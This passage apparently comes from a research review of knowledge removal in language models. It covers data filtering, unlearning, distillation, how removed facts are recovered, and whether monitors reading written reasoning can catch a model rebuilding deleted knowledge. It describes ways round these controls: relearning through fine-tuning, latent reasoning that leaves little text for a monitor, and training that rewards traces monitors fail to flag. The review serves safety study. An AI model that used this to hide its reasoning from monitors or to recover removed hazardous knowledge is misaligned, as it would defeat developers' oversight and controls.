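| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Document filtering became slightly easier to undo as models grew, and adding RMU after training didn't change that. Token filtering became somewhat harder to undo, though this may be partly because the researchers removed more tokens at the largest size. Suppression's resistance to being undone increased the most. Its result at the largest size is more impressive because the researchers used a weaker setting for that model, which also lost less biology knowledge than the models with token filtering or RMU.

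These figures show removal getting stronger in absolute terms but weaker relative to pretraining. The largest model was trained on about nine times as much pretraining text as the smallest, but the amount needed to undo suppression rose only about fivefold, so even the best method took a smaller share of pretraining to undo. Rathi and Radford report their results as shares and found a decline for every method, steepest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much medical text as undoing token filtering with a placeholder. The share is more useful for comparing removal with the effort of building the model, although the absolute amount matters more if the obstacle is finding suitable text.

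The figures in the table are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that EleutherAI's filtered models withstood, but the tests measured success differently. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by learning how such articles are written. EleutherAI asked about particular facts, which take more text to learn.

### Text that a filter misses

The opposing pressure comes from text that the filter misses. GPT-2, for example, learned its basic French from scraps such as a man's remark that he is not the cleverest in the world but "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A filter that sorts whole documents by language would probably have classified the document containing that remark as English and kept it, since nearly all of its words are English.

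Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, argue that the documents a filter misses become a bigger problem as models grow. Suppose a training collection contains a million documents on an unwanted subject and the filter finds 99% of them, leaving 10,000. A larger model needs more training data, and if its collection is ten times the size, the same filter leaves 100,000. The larger model also learns more from each one. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious text in the training data. That research found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same held for missed text, filters would have to become more accurate to give the same protection. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because people write poisoned documents to change a model, whereas a missed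 passage may mention the subject only in passing.

More accurate filters are hard to build. Rathi and Radford's best token filter disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they added random errors, even small increases in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. They had also prepared their labels with models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Even a filter with a very simple rule can let through text it should remove. Freiberger reports in *Talkie Is a Vintage LLM AI Time Machine* that talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, has information about some later events.

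Still, the filter that produced the 7,000-fold slowdown had that 11% error rate, so at 1.8 billion parameters the text it missed had not cancelled out the benefits of filtering. Nobody has shown at what model size it would, if at all.

Shilov and colleagues tried to make missed text less important. Their method, selective gradient masking, gives the unwanted subject its own small part of the network:

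1. They reserve part of each layer. In one test this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the layer's 2,048 hidden units.
2. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights.
3. Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
4. Text without a clear label trains the whole network normally.
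5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Text on the subject that nobody labelled enters training at the fourth step, where it could in principle change any weight. But by then the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in the subject, so the unlabelled text mostly changes that part too. The last step then removes much of what the model learned from this text.

To measure this, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. Afterwards the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio leakage:

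965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With ordinary filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from text the filter misses in the usual way. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is what a developer would want.

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of other knowledge, the masked model retained less biology knowledge than filtered ones did, but masking required about 5% to 6% more compute. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU and 325 for one trained without the biology articles, so the advantage over filtering was small. They describe the results as a proof of concept, since their models are orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems. Masking also doesn't prevent inference, because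 the network keeps its chemistry and medicine, along with whatever those subjects imply about biology.

### Memory that unlearning leaves behind

Many methods applied after training hide knowledge instead of erasing it, so a correct answer from an unlearned model could come from memory or from reasoning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that rules out reasoning.

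They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning process. The process has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. In other words, the weights would look the same after unlearning, apart from random variation, if the organization had started a year later. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history knows that the organization is not a million years old, and no unlearning method could be blamed for leaving that in place.

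Deeb and Roger then chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the exact years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. If a model that has been reminded of some of these facts can again give the others, the others must still have been in its weights. This happened with every method they tested. For knowledge from pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of their earlier accuracy.

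The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. Unlearning did seem to erase these. The researchers conclude that tests on facts added this way may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for real knowledge. This is a reason for caution about results from invented worlds like Wu and colleagues' families, because the models had also only just learned those facts.

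Later work builds on the distillation experiment described earlier and offers a possible remedy. That experiment copied a model that had never seen the unwanted material. Developers don't normally have such a model, so in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) copied ordinary unlearned models into new networks. The copies reproduced the wanted behaviour but mostly lacked the hidden knowledge. In some cases they relearned the unwanted material almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered text.

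Copying into an empty network costs nearly as much as training a new model, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network the noise replaces. The damaged network then learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs. A larger α removes more of the residual memory but means the repair takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the repaired network resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of that model's compute, and the team had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

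Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on a general-knowledge exam by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues blame the drop on the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They did not measure how the method's effects change with model size.

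In one of their tasks, they removed multiplication and division from models that kept addition and subtraction. Multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, so multiplication can arguably be deduced from what the models kept. Even so, the model that had seen only addition and subtraction learned the missing skills slowly from examples. These were small networks without training in long written reasoning, which would have been the obvious way to derive multiplication from addition.

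If an unlearned model can still work out an answer, distillation probably won't remove that ability, because a network that copies the model's outputs well will probably be able to work out the answer too.

### Telling memory from inference

Deeb and Roger had ruled out inference, so they could attribute correct answers to memory. Testing for inference requires a model that never learned the fact, so that it can't answer from memory. The table shows how to interpret a correct answer in each case.

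| What the model went through | The fact follows from its other knowledge | The fact doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| It learned the fact and then lost it through unlearning | Memory or inference | Memory |
| Its training text never stated the fact | Inference | A lucky guess |

Real filters miss some text, so a filtered model could also answer correctly because it learned the fact from text the filter missed. One test would be to compare questions about removed facts that follow from other facts with questions about removed facts that don't. Missed text should help with both kinds, whereas inference should help only with the first. If a filtered model did much better on the first kind, and both kinds had been about equally common in the original text, the difference would be good evidence of recomposition.

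The most direct recent test used unlearning, so it can't fully separate the two explanations. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) unlearned 20 famous algorithms from three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave the models programming problems that each required one of the unlearned algorithms. The models could reason in writing, run code and revise their attempts after feedback.

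Without a hint, the models never recovered nine of the 20 algorithms, including Knuth–Morris–Pratt, which Yang had suggested for this kind of experiment. They did much better with Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, which one model recovered in 56% of attempts and another in 88%. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with lower difficulty ratings, but no model recovered any of the six hardest.

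Among the easier methods, the models failed on one that finds the item making up more than half of a list by cancelling out pairs of different items. Both reasoning models could nearly always write the few-line program from step-by-step instructions, but neither came up with the idea in 128 attempts, so even a short derivation can evidently be hard to find.

Longer thinking seems to have helped. The two models trained to reason at length succeeded in 30% and 35% of attempts on average, while a version of one of them without that training succeeded in 7%. But some of the improvement could come from better use of residual memory. Zhao and colleagues found that stopping the original models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, lowered their success by 19% to 39%, so the models normally rely heavily on recognising which algorithm a problem calls for.

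Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models could reinvent, since any residual memory would only raise them. That is mostly fair, although the unlearning also rewarded the models for not revealing the algorithms, which might have discouraged them from using ones they still knew. The researchers kept programming problems out of that training to reduce this risk. With step-by-step hints, both reasoning models solved problems for all 20 algorithms at least some of the time, so they had not lost the ability to program. The limit applies to models of up to 12 billion parameters, and a frontier model might reinvent several of the nine.

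### The missing measurement

Zhao and colleagues would have preferred to use models that had never seen the algorithms, but considered them too expensive to train. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which researchers filter a subject out of the pretraining data, train the resulting model to reason at length, and measure how much of the subject it can work out. The filtering experiments used weak reasoners, and the strong reasoners that researchers test have usually been trained on text about nearly every subject.

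Models trained on historical text provide the closest test. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters whose astronomy came only from texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It occasionally produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but never a coherent argument for it. It had made such statements more often before its training on the astronomy texts, which suggests it was loosely recombining words rather than inferring. The model had read only about 30 million tokens and had trouble staying consistent from one sentence to the next, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models.

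Talkie is a better candidate because it is far larger. Its download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, lists 260 billion tokens of training text and offers a twin with the same design and training compute for comparing historical and modern models. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the developers planned a much larger version for summer 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether a model whose knowledge ends in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

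That would be a spectacular result, but failure would be hard to interpret, because almost no human could have done it either. Testing ordinary medical facts would be more informative for developers. Some of these facts follow from biology in a few steps, and others rest on the results of clinical trials. If a filtered model recovered more of the derivable facts as it grew and thought for longer, but no more of the trial-based ones, then premise 1 would hold for part of medicine and premise 7 for the rest. Developers could judge how long filtering is likely to last far better from the balance between the two kinds of fact than from a compute slowdown.

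## Does it matter whether the reasoning is hidden or written?

If a model can rebuild deleted knowledge only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor has a chance to stop it. The third view relies on that chance. It dates from a time when models were bad at combining facts without written steps. The strongest models are now much better at this, so the argument applies to fewer cases.

### Recalling, joining and checking

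Suppose a developer has filtered all advice on baking in the mountains out of a model's training data, and someone asks the model how to adapt a sponge cake for La Paz. The model has to recall that air pressure falls with altitude and that gas bubbles expand more at low pressure. It has to combine these facts to conclude that the batter will rise too fast. It should then check the remedy, for instance by working out whether less baking powder would leave the cake flat.

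A model can recall a familiar fact in a single forward pass, without writing anything. Models have also become better at combining facts without writing down intermediate results. They usually failed at this before, so it seemed that any rebuilding would leave text for a monitor to read. Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra can follow four or five remembered facts in a row without writing. If a removed item is only two or three familiar facts away from what such a model kept, the premise that rebuilding takes too many steps to do without writing (premise 9) is probably false.

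Writing out the reasoning plausibly still matters for long derivations, especially those that need trial and error. In one of Zhao and colleagues' successful runs, a model reached something like Dijkstra's algorithm only in the eleventh round of writing, testing and correcting programs. A second copy of the model also commented on each failed program. Without those comments, the models wrote less in each later round and soon gave up. No model is known to do that much searching in a single pass, and a model can't run a program without first writing it.

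Even so, a model with better latent reasoning can write less. If a derivation has n steps and the model can take k of them silently between one written result and the next, the number of intermediate results it has to write is about

n/k − 1

A model that works through 24 steps one at a time leaves 23 intermediate results for a monitor to read, while a model that takes four at a time leaves five. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide. The more steps a model takes at a time, the more the monitor has to infer about what happened between the written results, and it may not recognise where they lead.

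### Why writing sets the upper limit

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5, on two-hop questions with and without written reasoning. Both models failed most of the questions without it but got more than 90% right when they could write out their reasoning.

Writing out the reasoning helps so much because each written token adds another forward pass. A network with L layers that writes T tokens can run up to L × T layers in sequence. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is up to 60,000 layers instead of 60.

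A model that reasons in writing can also use whatever it works out silently, so the amount it can rebuild with written reasoning is the most it can rebuild at all. Someone monitoring that reasoning would miss whatever the model can rebuild without writing. If a filtered model recovered 40% of the removed facts with written reasoning and 10% without it, roughly three quarters of what it could recover would depend on text that a monitor could read.

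This limit applies to what a model can do, and its score on a particular test may not reflect that. For example, a model may have learned to refuse in its reasoning, or it may abandon a correct first guess as it reasons. Both possibilities complicate tests of unlearning.

### Forgotten facts in the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long reasoning trace before giving a final answer. Most unlearning methods predate these models. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two reasoning models and examined both the traces and the final answers on WMDP questions. They used another language model to judge the traces. A trace counted as leaking if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out an option or pointed towards the right answer.

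The team also proposed a method, R²MU, which scrambles the model's activations on reasoning about the removed subject as well. To protect general reasoning, it penalises changes in activations on worked mathematics problems.

| Model | Treatment | Correct final answers | Traces that leak | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 61.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
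| 8 billion parameters | RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 52.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | None | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | R²MU | 30.7% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

RMU brought the accuracy of final answers close to the 25% expected from guessing, but many reasoning traces still leaked the knowledge, and the larger model leaked more. This partly supports the third view, since a monitor could have caught the knowledge in the written text. But the models had learned the subject before RMU, so the leaks may well be residual memory. They don't show that a model would write out a fact it was working out for the first time.

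R²MU seems to solve the problem, but it can have a serious side effect. When Maccoby and Wang (2026) used it in *REDaCT* to remove facts about invented authors, the model's reasoning on at least 95% of questions about those authors broke down into repetition or nonsense and never reached an answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues could have missed this because they tested reasoning on mathematics and science, and counted a reasoning trace of irrelevant text as a success.

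Maccoby and Wang took their invented authors from *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025), a benchmark that adds written reasoning to questions about fictional writers. When Yoon and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" but left its reasoning alone, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for forgetting in its answers and only 0.08 in its reasoning. Training against the reasoning alone often worked better. With gradient ascent on the smallest set of invented authors, training against the reasoning suppressed the answers more than training against the answers themselves did, probably because it disrupted the steps leading to them.

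Yoon and colleagues also asked the models the same questions with full reasoning, with a short stock phrase in place of the reasoning, and with no reasoning. With the stock phrase or no reasoning, the models were slower to lose the targeted answers during unlearning, and some eventually revealed more of them than they did with full reasoning. One method trained the model to refuse immediately. It appeared to have erased the facts completely when the model reasoned normally, but the model still revealed much of the targeted material when it answered without reasoning.

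The model had probably learned to refuse during its reasoning but still had the facts in its weights, so skipping the reasoning also skipped the refusal. If so, the result is not a counterexample to the claim that writing sets the upper limit. A developer who tested the model only in its normal mode would have overestimated how much knowledge had been removed.

The effect also doesn't always go in the same direction. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) taught a model distinctive phrases about 60 invented authors, applied unlearning and then gave it the start of each phrase. The full phrase appeared in 83% of the reasoning traces and 60% of the answers. Replacing the trace with a short neutral sentence lowered the figure for answers to 37%, but in a second run with a different random seed it raised the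 figure to 100%. They conclude that a gap between trace and answer neither proves nor rules out that the weights still hold the fact. The experiment was small and artificial, but it is a good reason not to treat a trace as a direct record of what a network's weights hold, as premise 10 requires.

*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports another mismatch between written reasoning and answers, this time after an attempt to remove a reasoning skill. Unlearning made the written solutions less probable but the correct final answers more probable, even though the model solved fewer problems. When training could change all the weights, the average token of the correct answer became more than two and a half times as probable. If this also happens with hazardous knowledge, unlearning could suppress the text that a monitor relies on while leaving the model able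 to produce the answer.

### When somebody supplies the missing knowledge

One objection to this whole discussion is that recomposition is the lesser worry. A model has no need to work out a missing fact if a user or a search tool can put it in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and they include knowledge that the model never learned as well as knowledge that a developer removed. Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after removal and X̂ a set of questions about the removed subject. Ununlearning succeeds if some added context makes the second model behave like the first:

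M(X̂) ≈ M̂(context + X̂)

In their tiger example, the context is the definition of a tiger.

EleutherAI tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. It wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, and combining it with filtering protected better than either method alone. But no combination remained effective when the team both trained the model further on the subject and gave it the abstract.

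A person who supplies the missing knowledge must already have it. EleutherAI makes this point about search tools, arguing that the model adds little if the person could have used the tool directly to find the information. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with hints give an idea of how much a person has to contribute. A general hint about the approach raised the two reasoning models' average success from 30% to 39% and from 35% to 41%. Step-by-step instructions raised it to about 73% in both, but anyone who can write those instructions doesn't need the model to reinvent the algorithm.

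This reply is right about a user who has all the needed information or none of it, but many people will have some of it. For one shortest-route method, Bellman–Ford, the general hint alone raised one model's success rate from 34% to 81%. A partial clue can shorten a derivation enough for the model to finish it, and the result then depends on both outside help and recomposition. A model can also explain a document that its user has found but can't understand. EleutherAI's test doesn't measure that benefit, because its questions were easy for anyone who had the abstract.

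The reply also works better for filtering than for unlearning. Qian and colleagues recovered many suppressed answers without giving the models any new knowledge. Nobody had to know the facts already, because the models still had them in some form. With five of the six unlearning methods, answers to multi-hop questions were generally easier to recover than answers to direct ones.

Recomposition therefore matters most when the user lacks the knowledge and can't easily look it up. Removal is also most useful in those cases, since deleting a fact that anyone can find in a minute provides little protection.

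### Hosted and downloadable models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen the prompts, the documents that search tools fetch, the written reasoning and the answers. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) treats such checks as one of three layers of control, along with the choice of training data and the training methods. EleutherAI points out that a hosted model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage, because the company could filter a sensitive subject out of the model, keep the material in a separate database and connect that database only for trusted users.

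Maccoby and Wang's method is a small working example of screening the reasoning. A detector reads each sentence of the trace, and when it finds a forgotten fact, the system cuts the trace there and steers the model towards a refusal. On 400 questions about forgotten authors, the detector found a leak in every trace, and one correction was always enough. It raised no false alarms on questions about other authors. Replies to questions about the forgotten authors took 5.9% longer. The method also kept the forgotten facts out of answers to new questions that combined several of them.

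Catching a derivation would be harder because the detector was trained on labelled examples of the forgotten facts, and a developer may not know in advance which harmless facts lead to a dangerous conclusion. Maccoby and Wang also expect the detector to have trouble with leaks spread over several sentences, and a derivation from individually harmless facts would probably be spread out in this way.

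If the reasoning is hidden, the company can still check the final answer, because a filter can recognise a forbidden answer without access to the steps behind it. But the company loses the early warning that written reasoning could provide. This matters most when the answer is short. A quantity or the name of a material may look harmless by itself, while the written reasoning would have revealed its purpose. Shumailov and colleagues doubt that filters can catch everything, because whether a query is harmful often depends on its context. Even a refusal can show the user which line of inquiry the developer considers dangerous.

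If a company trains a model to avoid the monitor's alarms, it rewards any trace that the monitor fails to flag, including one in which the model does the same reasoning but writes less of it down. Using the alarms only to stop replies avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model.

None of these checks protects a model whose weights are public, and its developer can't recall downloaded copies. Before publishing the weights, a developer therefore needs to know how much the model can rebuild with unlimited written reasoning. A low score without written reasoning is weak evidence about this.
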